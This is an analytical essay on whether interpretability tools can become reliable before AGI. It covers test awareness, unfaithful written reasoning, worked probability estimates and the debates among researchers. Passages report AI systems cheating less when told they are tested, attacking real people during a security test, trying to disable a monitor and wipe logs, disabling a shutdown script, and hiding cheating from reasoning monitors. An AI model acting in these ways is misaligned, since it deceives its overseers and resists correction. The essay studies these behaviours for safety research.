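It is becoming common for models to recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic says this tendency makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In 2025, the company withheld some results for Claude Haiku 4.5 for a similar reason. A passage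 quoted by the programmer Simon Willison explains that the model had recognised so many of the scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime that Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them.

Recognising a test seems to affect some models' behaviour more than others'. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far changed its behaviour only modestly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much bigger change in Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. When peralice added one line saying that a task was part of a benchmark, the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice's results are tentative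 because they come from one scenario and a few days' work.

Testers can tell a model that it is being tested without using interpretability, but removing a suspicion it already has is harder. They can make their scenarios more realistic, as Anthropic has done by basing some of them on real internal transcripts, but a more capable model may notice smaller clues. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its imperfect measurements show, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Testers can use interpretability to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so, and to weaken that recognition.

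### Reading what a model writes before it answers

Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts, which takes less work than examining its internals. A person or another model can do this without access to the weights, and sometimes a bad plan appears openly in the text. This should be most useful on long tasks, because models that can't write out their reasoning can complete only short ones. A model with a complicated plan will therefore probably have to put some of it into words.

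A model's written reasoning is also a product of training, and may not describe the computation that produced its action. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added two numbers was a harmless example. A more serious one came in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its task during a security test by the UK institute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Someone who read only its reasoning might have concluded that it had made an honest mistake.

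Written reasoning may also become less readable. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Better models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and future designs might pass numbers from one step to the next instead of words. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

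Anthropic acknowledged in its Sonnet 4.5 card that it had no good method for deciding how far to trust a model's written reasoning. One way to develop such a method is to compare the written reasoning with the model's internal activity, as the company later did for Mythos Preview. Interpretability might be useful even if researchers can examine only a small sample of transcripts, because they could use the sample to estimate how often the written reasoning is misleading.

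### Influence on release decisions

Analysis of its models' internals has informed Anthropic's release decisions, but the company gave other reasons for the main ones in 2026. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding ways to break into software. Interpretability researchers did take part in an earlier 24-hour period of testing, before Anthropic's staff could use the model in tools that let it act for them. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

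Anthropic again rated the risk as low for Mythos 5.2, and interpretability was one of several sources of evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. The card's argument is based mainly on what had changed since earlier models. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the rating but worries that this method could keep an old argument in use after it has stopped being convincing. If the tools missed something in an earlier model, a comparison with that model could miss it again.

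Interpretability, as currently used in safety testing, provides useful evidence but can't yet diagnose problems reliably. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment changed what people could reasonably conclude from a perfect score, and the Mythos Preview analysis cast doubt on a plausible excuse. But nobody has published how often the features for concealment stay inactive while a model is concealing something, or how often they are active when it isn't.

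The evidence is also selective, because developers decide which analyses of their own models to publish. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments without the weights, and the published examples don't show how many other analyses failed or found nothing. Developers do sometimes publish unfavorable results. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 result, for example, weakened one of the company's own best scores. But a system card that reports no alarming internal findings is only weak reassurance as long as outsiders cannot tell how likely the tools were to find a problem.

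## Comparing the two dates: when AGI may arrive and when interpretability may be ready

Developers already learn useful things by looking inside their models, but they can't yet diagnose problems reliably. How much this matters depends on whether reliable diagnosis or AGI comes first. Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives a date for each, and those dates suggest that reliable diagnosis may not come first.

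### Amodei's dates and Anthropic's goal

Amodei wants interpretability tools that work like an MRI scanner. A developer would scan a new model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that let users bypass its safeguards, correct the problems with further training, and scan again. On the field's current path, Amodei would "bet strongly" on having such tools within five to ten years, between spring 2030 and spring 2035. But he also thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it arrived at the end of 2027, the tools would be more than two years late at best and more than seven at worst.

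This comparison may overstate the gap. "As soon as" gives the early end of the range for AI, while someone who bets strongly on interpretability being ready by a certain date usually sees some chance of success well before then. A fair comparison needs a probability for each year.

The same essay sets a goal for Anthropic that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, at least two years earlier than Amodei's forecast for the scanner. The 2027 date is a goal rather than a forecast, and detecting most problems is easier than diagnosing a wide range of them in very advanced AI. Still, anyone who believed Amodei's forecast should have expected Anthropic to miss the goal.

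Anthropic's 2027 goal does not appear in the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the company's main safety targets. Until then, the roadmap had a more modest target for October 1, 2026, which was to include interpretability findings in assessments of its models' behaviour and to check its assessment methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned. Anthropic reported on October 19 that all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence, but that it had tested its arguments on misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It then retired the target while it considers which goals work best for alignment. The tests it cut back are the ones that could show how many problems its methods miss, so there is little public evidence about how close Anthropic is to its 2027 goal.

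Anthropic's interpretability team also used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks. It now gives more weight to research that can help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months, by the middle of 2028 (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. Another is that developers increasingly have to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it did something wrong. This work could bring Anthropic closer to detecting most problems, but it leaves less time for the complete explanations that a near-guarantee would need.

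The company still thinks its AI systems could plausibly, as early as the start of 2027, fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. If so, research that produces useful results by 2028 is a sensible choice, even if it delays a fuller understanding of these systems.

### Other forecasts of readiness

Forecasts of when interpretability will be ready are much scarcer than forecasts of AGI, and they tend to shift with the latest result. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes researchers' optimism in 2023, when they first split a small model's activity into readable features. In 2024 and 2025 they were discouraged, partly because teams mapping the same model got different results. By September 2026 the field was starting to seem exciting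 again. Amodei published his forecast a month after Google DeepMind's team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. He based his optimism largely on Anthropic's new work on circuits and on its auditing game.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay on single neurons renewed optimism about interpretability. He suggested, as a "highly speculative" point, that it might be far more tractable than researchers had assumed, possibly in the near term. According to Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, some people at OpenAI who do not work on interpretability treated the essay as a historic breakthrough, while specialists, including Leo Gao, were much calmer. Mowshowitz does not think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved. The specialists' reaction is probably the better guide, since clearer neurons remove one obstacle, but researchers would still have to explain how thousands of them produce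 a decision. Five to ten years from 2025 remains a reasonable range for when interpretability may be ready, with wide uncertainty at both ends.

### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose deep learning will produce AGI. The second column shows the chance that AGI arrives in each year, and the third shows the chance that reliable interpretability tools come before AGI if they are ready on January 1 of that year.

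| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that tools ready on January 1 come first |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 100% |
| 2028 | 20% | 80% |
| 2029 | 15% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 45% |
| 2031 | 8% | 35% |
| 2032 | 6% | 27% |
| 2033 | 21% (2033 or later) | 21% |

Each figure in the third column is the sum of the AGI chances from that year onwards. If *p(t)* is the chance that AGI arrives in year *t*, and the tools are ready at the start of year *T*, then

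P(tools first) = p(T) + p(T + 1) + p(T + 2) + …

Interpretability tools that are ready at the start of 2033 have a 21% chance of arriving before AGI. If researchers finish them two years sooner, at the start of 2031, the chance rises to 8 + 6 + 21 = 35%. Delaying AGI by two years has the same effect, because only the time between the two dates matters for this calculation. The 8% chance of AGI in 2031 moves to 2033 and the 6% chance for 2032 moves to 2034, so tools that are ready at the start of 2033 again have a 35% chance of coming first.

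Under this formula, having the tools at the start of year *T* − 1 instead of year *T* raises the chance that they are ready in time by p(T − 1), the chance that AGI arrives in year *T* − 1. Moving the date from 2033 to 2032 therefore adds six percentage points, while moving it from 2029 to 2028 adds 20. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2028, or certain to arrive after 2045, moving the date from 2033 to 2032 would add nothing.

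Faster interpretability research is therefore most valuable when the tools are likely to be finished in the same years that AGI is likely to arrive. A short AGI forecast does not by itself make speed more valuable. Christiano's guess that an hour of safety work might matter ten times more if AI arrives early similarly applies only if the work is far enough along to use.

The date when the tools will be ready is also uncertain. Suppose they are equally likely to be ready at the start of 2029, 2031 or 2033. The chance that they are ready before AGI arrives is the average of 60%, 35% and 21%, or about 39%. Speeding up the research by a year raises this chance by 12 percentage points, the average of the chances that AGI arrives in 2028, 2030 and 2032. Uncertainty about the tools makes a year's progress more likely to make some difference, because some of their possible dates probably fall near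 AGI's.

So far the example takes it for granted that AGI comes from deep learning and that the tools work on the network that developers eventually build. Suppose the chance of the first is 85% and the chance of the second, given the first, is 70%. The chance of having usable tools in time for a deep-learning AGI is then

0.85 × 0.70 × P(tools first)

This is 12.5% if the tools are ready at the start of 2033 and 20.8% if they are ready two years sooner. Having them two years sooner now adds about eight percentage points instead of 14. AGI from another method would probably come later, since its developers would first have to catch up with deep learning. Tools that still worked on such a system might then be ready in time anyway, so speeding up their development would add little.

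### What the example leaves out

The biggest simplification is treating the tools as either ready or useless. Amodei rejects this, arguing that every advance makes it easier to look inside models and find their problems. Suppose instead that the tools detect 30% of serious flaws at the start of 2027 and improve by ten percentage points a year until they reach 90% in 2033. With the same AGI dates, the average detection rate at the start of the year AGI arrives is 56.8%. If the research were a year ahead of this schedule, the average would be 64.7%.

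Under this assumption, a year's progress helps in every case where AGI arrives before 2033. That includes arrival in 2027, where the original example gave tools planned for 2033 no value. This is a better argument for urgency than one based on a single deadline, provided that partial tools reduce risk. They might not if a modest detection rate gave developers enough false confidence to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

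AGI may also arrive gradually, in which case researchers may face several deadlines instead of one, each requiring tools for a different kind of failure. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before most researchers would agree that AGI existed, so the deadline for reliable diagnosis has arguably passed for agents that can attack computer systems. The deadline for systems that run laboratories or replace managers may still be in the future.

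Tools that arrive one day before AGI would also be too late, because developers need time to scan a model, fix it and scan it again. Even a tool that arrives in time could later stop meeting the standard for reliable diagnosis if developers use its results to train models. Amodei recommends treating interpretability like a hidden exam and being very hesitant to train models directly on its results. If developers reward a model for showing no sign of deception on the scan, it may learn to deceive in a way the scan can't detect. Repeatedly using the results to adjust training carries the same risk, though the effect is more gradual.

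Finally, the calculation treats the two dates as independent, although the same advances in AI could bring both forward.

### Bringing the tools forward

Amodei's first recommendation is to recruit more researchers. Much of the work needs little computing power, so universities can do it, and he particularly encourages neuroscientists to join. He also tries to use competition between companies. Some lenders can't use AI to decide on mortgages because the law requires them to explain each decision. Anthropic planned to use interpretability to win customers in such industries, and Amodei advised rivals who disliked this to invest in interpretability themselves. Commercial demand could bring in money and staff, though a method that explains why a mortgage was refused may not help much in finding a model's hidden aims.

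Adding researchers will not speed up the work in proportion. Suppose the tools need six more years from the start of 2027, and half of that time goes to steps that must be done in sequence, such as trying a method, learning why it fails and designing the next. Doubling the number of researchers halves only the other three years, so the tools would be ready in the middle of 2031. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in that year, the chance that the tools are ready first rises from 21% to about 31%. The gain would be smaller if most of the new researchers worked on the same idea, as many people did with sparse autoencoders.

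AI could help more than new staff would, because developers can run thousands of copies of a model. Goodfire's agents already write descriptions of neurons. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that autonomous agents outperformed human researchers on the open alignment problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved on their results. This is good evidence that AI can do some safety research, but researchers can measure success on that problem by testing the strong model. Interpretability has no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful, and agents that optimise a poor measure could quickly produce many convincing but wrong explanations. Problems with strict scores, such as the tiny networks in *AlgZoo*, are probably a better place to start.

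The agents may not be trustworthy. The same blog reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 tasks known to be open to cheating. When it could not solve a hard proof honestly, it tried to shut down the program monitoring it and wipe the log. It tried to get around its restrictions in 38% of sessions with one prompt and 86% with a more aggressive one, compared with 0% and 2% for the model it was trained from. Anthropic built this model to misbehave, so the figures don't describe its products. But an auditor with the same flaw could wrongly pass another model. Researchers could test automated auditors by planting flaws in models without telling the auditors, which would also provide the miss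 rates that the field lacks.

Even successful automation of research might not change whether AGI or mature interpretability comes first. If AI triples the speed of all research, tools that would have taken six years take two, but AGI that would have taken three years takes one. Automation can change the order only if AI speeds up interpretability more than the rest of AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei observes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because it helps to build its successors. Companies decide what their automated researchers work on and how much computing power they get, so they could favour interpretability, though they would have to give up some commercial progress.

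### Export controls and spare time

Amodei's 2025 essay also proposes a way to delay AGI, which relies on US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China. If effective export controls gave democracies a lead of one or two years, he argues, they could use part of it to make interpretability more reliable before building the most powerful AI. Without the controls, he expected the United States and China to reach that stage at the same time, and thought competition would then make any slowdown essentially impossible.

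In the example, a one-year delay raises the chance that tools planned for 2033 come first from 21% to 27%, and a two-year delay raises it to 35%. But export controls only create the lead, and someone then has to decide to use it to slow down. If there is a one in four chance of that decision, a possible two-year delay adds 3.5 points on average instead of 14. Amodei admitted in a footnote that he was "quite skeptical" of any slowdown, even among companies in democratic countries, because AI is so valuable. He thought that compelling evidence of danger might just make one possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence.

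By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down, but he gave two other reasons: the faster pace of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. Both could be observed without looking inside the models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. If he is right, the lead is already large enough to allow a slowdown, and the main obstacle is getting American companies and the government to use it.

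### The 2026 proposals to slow down

Amodei's September essay argues for slowing improvements in AI's capabilities without halting training. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. He thinks interpretability would benefit, along with alignment, testing and how carefully companies run their systems, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also notes.

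He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models already cheat, deceive and attack computer systems, so researchers have something relevant to study. This is a good reason to think a year of delay would be more useful now. It would also give researchers longer to study each model before its successor replaced it.

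In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that includes speed limits. Companies might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. About eight 90-day waits would add up to two years. The real delay could be longer, because slowing each generation also slows the ones that build on it, or shorter, if developers used the time to prepare the next training run.

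Voluntary pauses have been shorter still. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in September, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In the worked example, a two-week delay adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the chance that tools planned for 2033 arrive before AGI.

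Politics is the most obvious obstacle to a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A voluntary White House accord has since supported steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators, but evaluators alone don't slow AI development.

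Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supported the plan but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release would give interpretability researchers more time to examine a model before millions of people used it. But it would not delay the first AGI, which its developer might use internally before releasing it.

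Critics also doubt that the companies will follow through. Mowshowitz reports that they have not given evaluators all the access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a critic's list of Anthropic's actions. These include spending heavily on computing power to speed up AI research and dropping its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. This record doesn't refute the argument for pacing, but it is a reason to put more trust in rules that bind every company than in promises.

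Ball objects that all four areas produce knowledge that stays inside the companies. This matters for the comparison of dates because tools that only Anthropic has would not help another company that reached AGI first.

Slowing AI by two years could also postpone medical treatments, whereas finishing interpretability tools two years sooner would not. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. However, a delay gives every kind of safety work more time, so it would still help if interpretability turned out to be the wrong approach.

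### AI systems designed by AI

All these calculations assume that the amount of interpretability work left is fixed. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, give two reasons to doubt this in a June 2026 article described in TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up*. The first is what they call operational opacity. They argue that when AI systems design and refine other AI systems, performance can improve while people understand less and less about how the new systems work. The second is interactional opacity, which arises when AI agents communicate with one another in ways that gradually become less like human language and reasoning.

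A simple calculation shows how this could affect the date for the tools. Suppose six years of work remain, but each year changes in the design of AI add *d* years of new work. The time needed is then

6/(1 − d)

If *d* is one third, the tools take nine years and are ready at the start of 2036 instead of 2033. If *d* is one half, they take 12 years, and if it reaches one, researchers never catch up. In the first two cases, finishing some of the work sooner would save more time than in the original example, because researchers would have fewer years to fall behind. At *d* = 1/3, completing one year's worth of work now brings the final date forward by a year and a half.

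Nobody has measured *d*, and it could be negative. Cammarata found that a better architecture made an image network much easier to interpret, and AI systems that design new models could look for more such improvements if their developers asked them to. Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which fits the warning better but doesn't show that AI-led design caused the change.

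Horvitz and West recommend that AI systems which help develop other systems also produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine. Researchers would have to check these explanations, because a model can wrongly describe how it does even simple addition. Horvitz and West also recommend studying groups of interacting agents and encouraging them to communicate in ways people can follow. They do not think people need to understand every parameter, because partial understanding can reveal a risk before it becomes too deeply embedded to undo. They also warn that people may gradually lose interest in understanding AI, in which case interpretability tools could be ready in time but go unused.

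## Whether a short deadline calls for more interpretability or for other research

A year's progress in interpretability makes it more likely that its tools will be ready before AGI, but a year's progress in another kind of safety research might reduce the danger more. People who agree that deep learning will probably produce AGI soon still disagree about which field the next researcher should join. Some of those who doubt it should be interpretability have built interpretability tools themselves.

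### One imperfect safeguard among several

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind writes that he expects no current line of research, internal or behavioural, to produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, meaning those far more capable than people. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He used to think that looking inside models was the only realistic way to build such safeguards, because a deceptive AI can say whatever its testers want to hear but would have much more trouble faking its internal processes.

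He complains that supporters of interpretability apply a double standard, recognising that a model can fake good behaviour but overlooking equally deep problems with their own tools. Finding a circuit for deception is evidence of deception, but researchers who find none may have missed it. In the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid this problem by running only that part. Others replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20–50% of the small pieces of models they address, and that pieces which look harmless separately might do something harmful together.

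Nanda also argues that unreliable methods are worth having, especially if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of *k* methods misses a dangerous model with probability *m*. The methods fail independently, except that a share *s* of dangerous models can fool all of them. The chance that every method misses is then

P(all miss) = s + (1 − s)mᵏ

| Methods used (each misses 20%) | No model can fool them all | 5% of dangerous models can fool them all |
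|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 24% |
| Two | 4% | 8.8% |
| Three | 0.8% | 5.8% |

These figures are invented, but they show why Nanda can be pessimistic about superintelligence and still want interpretability. Adding methods helps a great deal until most of the remaining risk comes from failures the methods share, and then hardly helps. A superintelligent system that knew about every method might fool them all, so *s* could be large, but *s* may be small for the less capable but still dangerous systems that will probably come first.

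The other methods he has in mind include behavioural tests. Testers can ask many copies of a model the same question, without letting them coordinate, and look for inconsistent answers. They can also insert into a model's written reasoning the conclusion that it is not being tested, or set traps that seem to offer a chance to misbehave. In 2025 he thought that reading a model's reasoning was probably an easier way than interpretability to make early powerful systems safer. That seems less certain now that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

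One reader objected that evidence from inside a model is sometimes more than an extra layer, because behaviour alone can't separate a safe model from a dangerous one that gives the same answers. The reader concluded that some kinds of research may have to advance together, because progress in one can't make up for a gap in another. The objection is correct that internal evidence is necessary in such a case, but it doesn't show that anyone can get enough of it. Another reader pointed to a probe from Apollo Research that detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

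Researchers in AI control are more pessimistic than Nanda. They assume that a model may be hostile and try to get useful work from it while preventing serious damage. One of them agreed with Nanda that the field had overemphasized interpretability, but expected the most dangerous models to reason in ways nobody can read. Control researchers therefore prefer safeguards that depend on what a model can do, because these should work whatever the model is thinking.

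### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models that stand in for the eventual goal. One such task is finding a hidden goal that someone else has planted in a model. The team tries the simplest method first and develops something more elaborate only if that fails.

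The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was an important reason. For much of 2024 it had tried to make them reconstruct a model's activity more accurately, but nobody could say how accurate a reconstruction had to be, or what a small improvement would let anyone do. The team learned far more from practical tests, including the one on harmful requests. Complete reverse-engineering also looked no closer. Models had begun to reason at length and use tools, which made their computations much more complicated. And when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts compensate, an effect called "self-repair", so the experiment is misleading about what the first part does.

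This argument depends only partly on the deadline. The team thinks AGI within two to five years is likely enough to make work that would produce results by then especially valuable. But even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would want results within about ten, because it thinks research moves faster with frequent feedback.

One of its own investigations used this approach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they never had to look inside the network. This is a good argument for trying simpler methods first,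 although a model hiding its motives might also have written confused reasoning and then complied.

In a companion piece, Google DeepMind distinguishes between incriminating a model and exonerating it. Investigating why a model put a security flaw into a program requires evidence about one action, while certifying the model as safe requires ruling out every hidden aim. The team considers its tools good for such investigations but too incomplete for certification. This division of labour is realistic, but an investigation needs an incident, and a capable model with bad aims might give no sign of them until it did something irreversible.

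Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, describes Nanda's change of mind as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thinks this is a mistake because people who choose projects by expected impact are less likely to make fundamental discoveries, which often come from curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories or if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Ngo fears that a generation of researchers has given up on understanding intelligence without quite noticing.

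Ngo's critics reply that most progress comes from modest steps, and that a large reduction in risk is valuable even if it solves nothing. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected science might produce the most important results, and its team disagrees internally about how much of it to do. But it thinks interpretability already attracts too much of this work because researchers enjoy it. Ngo's historical examples also don't suit a short deadline. Darwin, for instance, published about 20 years after he thought of natural selection. Such research is certainly worth funding if AGI is decades away, but a society that expects AGI in three years can't count on the results arriving in time unless AI speeds up the work.

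### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should keep aiming for full understanding. One of his two reasons is that partial methods can mislead. He compares them to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives the programmer small clues that may add up to a false picture. A debugger that shows the program's whole state can reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

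Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will outlast those models. Suppose a developer finds that subtracting a pattern of activity stops a model from lying in tests. The pattern might represent an intention to deceive, or it might only represent phrases that liars in the training data often use. If it only represents the phrases, the method could stop working as soon as a new model lied in different words. A developer who knew why the method worked would have some warning of this. Gao compares using a method without that knowledge to fixing software by changing settings at random until the problem goes away.

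One reply is that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Answering questions one at a time doesn't avoid this problem, because to be certain of a single answer, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network could overturn it. If Gao would accept answers that are well supported but not certain, his goal starts to resemble Google DeepMind's.

The reply refutes the idea of complete human understanding, but Gao's reasons mostly still hold. Researners can learn why one safety method works from a thorough account of that method and the parts of the network it affects, without having to explain everything. His argument therefore supports seeking deeper explanations than a proxy task might require, but not complete understanding.

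Another reader added that deeper understanding would let researchers correct the cause of a problem directly and rely less on a detector used in training, which would reduce the risk of models learning to evade it. That reader thought ambitious research could still finish in time, since AGI may be more than a few years away and AI could do much of the work. By this standard, a project is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, even if its present results look very limited.

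### The sceptics

Some critics would cut back interpretability research much more sharply. They argue that it can't work, that safety doesn't need it, or that it speeds up dangerous AI. These are separate claims, though they are easily confused.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that reverse-engineering can't work because neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists study without tracing every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to use, perhaps a paragraph, will leave out the rare cases where simple rules fail, which are often the dangerous ones. They also list many disappointing results. In one language model, a neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning responded to quite different sentences when researchers changed the dataset.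 Maps that supposedly showed which parts of an image a network had relied on hardly changed when researchers scrambled some of its layers. In 2023, a months-long study of Chinchilla found neurons that seemed responsible for one task, but they did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Peter Park made a related argument in 2022 from his background in biology and social science. He thinks AGI will probably be "computationally irreducible", meaning that there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to let it do it. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years, but ecologists often can't predict what an invasive species will do. Park cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, which spent $1.6 billion and made little progress towards its goal of a predictive model of the brain. He would put more trust in simple restrictions on what an AI can do.

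Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This is encouraging but doesn't answer the point about length. A better answer is that most safety questions don't require predicting everything a model will do. Park accepts that ecologists can often explain in hindsight an event they could not have predicted, and the investigations Google DeepMind recommends are explanations of that kind. His argument does count heavily against a near-guarantee, which has to cover situations nobody has seen. But his alternative is to run the system in its real environment, which a developer can't safely do with a model that might be dangerous.

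Hendrycks and Hiscott also reject less of interpretability than their title suggests. They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers still look inside the model, finding patterns across many neurons and then strengthening or weakening them. Four months after their article, Anthropic used such patterns to weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, and Google DeepMind notes that the best of them came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The experiment undermines Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that a decade of interpretability had produced almost nothing of value, but supports their preference for working from the top down.

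*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) makes the fullest case that safety doesn't need interpretability. Segerie predicted that if a company discovered deception in a language model, it would most likely do so by ordinary prompting. He also expected the first human-level systems to need written reasoning for any elaborate plan, and thought reading it would be far easier than decoding the network. He added that even perfect interpretability would leave many dangers in place, just as a complete understanding of nuclear weapons has not made them safe. He preferred work on adversarial testing, technical support for regulation, and a culture in which companies slow down.

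Potts defends interpretability, but he concedes much of this. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would spend heavily on adversarial behavioural testing first. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expected behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rose. By late 2026 leading models often identified their situation as a possible test, so that failure had already begun, and Segerie's claim was harder to defend than it had been in 2023.

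His evidence about which fields newcomers choose still deserves attention, because even a valuable field can attract too large a share of them. At one advanced AI safety training course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability, and at a series of research hackathons, interpretability drew about three times as many participants as the other subjects did.

The claim that interpretability speeds up AI rests partly on induction heads, which are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. Segerie complains that their discovery led to better model designs. Potts counts it as a success because it helped researchers improve state-space models, a rival to the standard architecture. Both are right about the facts, but the net effect depends on whether interpretability research brings reliable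 tools forward by more than it brings AGI forward. For example, a project that speeds up the tools by a year and AGI by a month still gains 11 months. Nobody has measured this for interpretability as a whole. Segerie suspects that companies will find it easier to use new findings to improve performance than safety, because performance is easier to measure. That is a good reason to be careful about publishing some results, but it does little to justify abandoning tools that detect concealment.

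### If AGI needs a different method

All these positions assume that research on today's models will be useful for AGI. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, doubts this. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he compares language models to chess engines, which become much stronger with every version and still won't take over the world. He expects language models to remain bad at some of the things that matter most. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that superintelligence will come from "brain-like AGI" instead, and estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance expect language models to lead to it.

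In the design Byrnes has in mind, a learning algorithm like that of the brain's cortex builds a model of the world, and separate built-in drives determine what the system wants. He wants researchers to work out how to design safe drives before anyone works out the learning algorithm. He argues that good motives won't appear by themselves. A program that plays *Pac-Man* with a reward that is always zero will keep acting at random and will never start trying to help the ghosts. He therefore studies the parts of the brain that produce human drives, and thinks that detailed research on the cortex would mostly bring AGI closer without making it safer.

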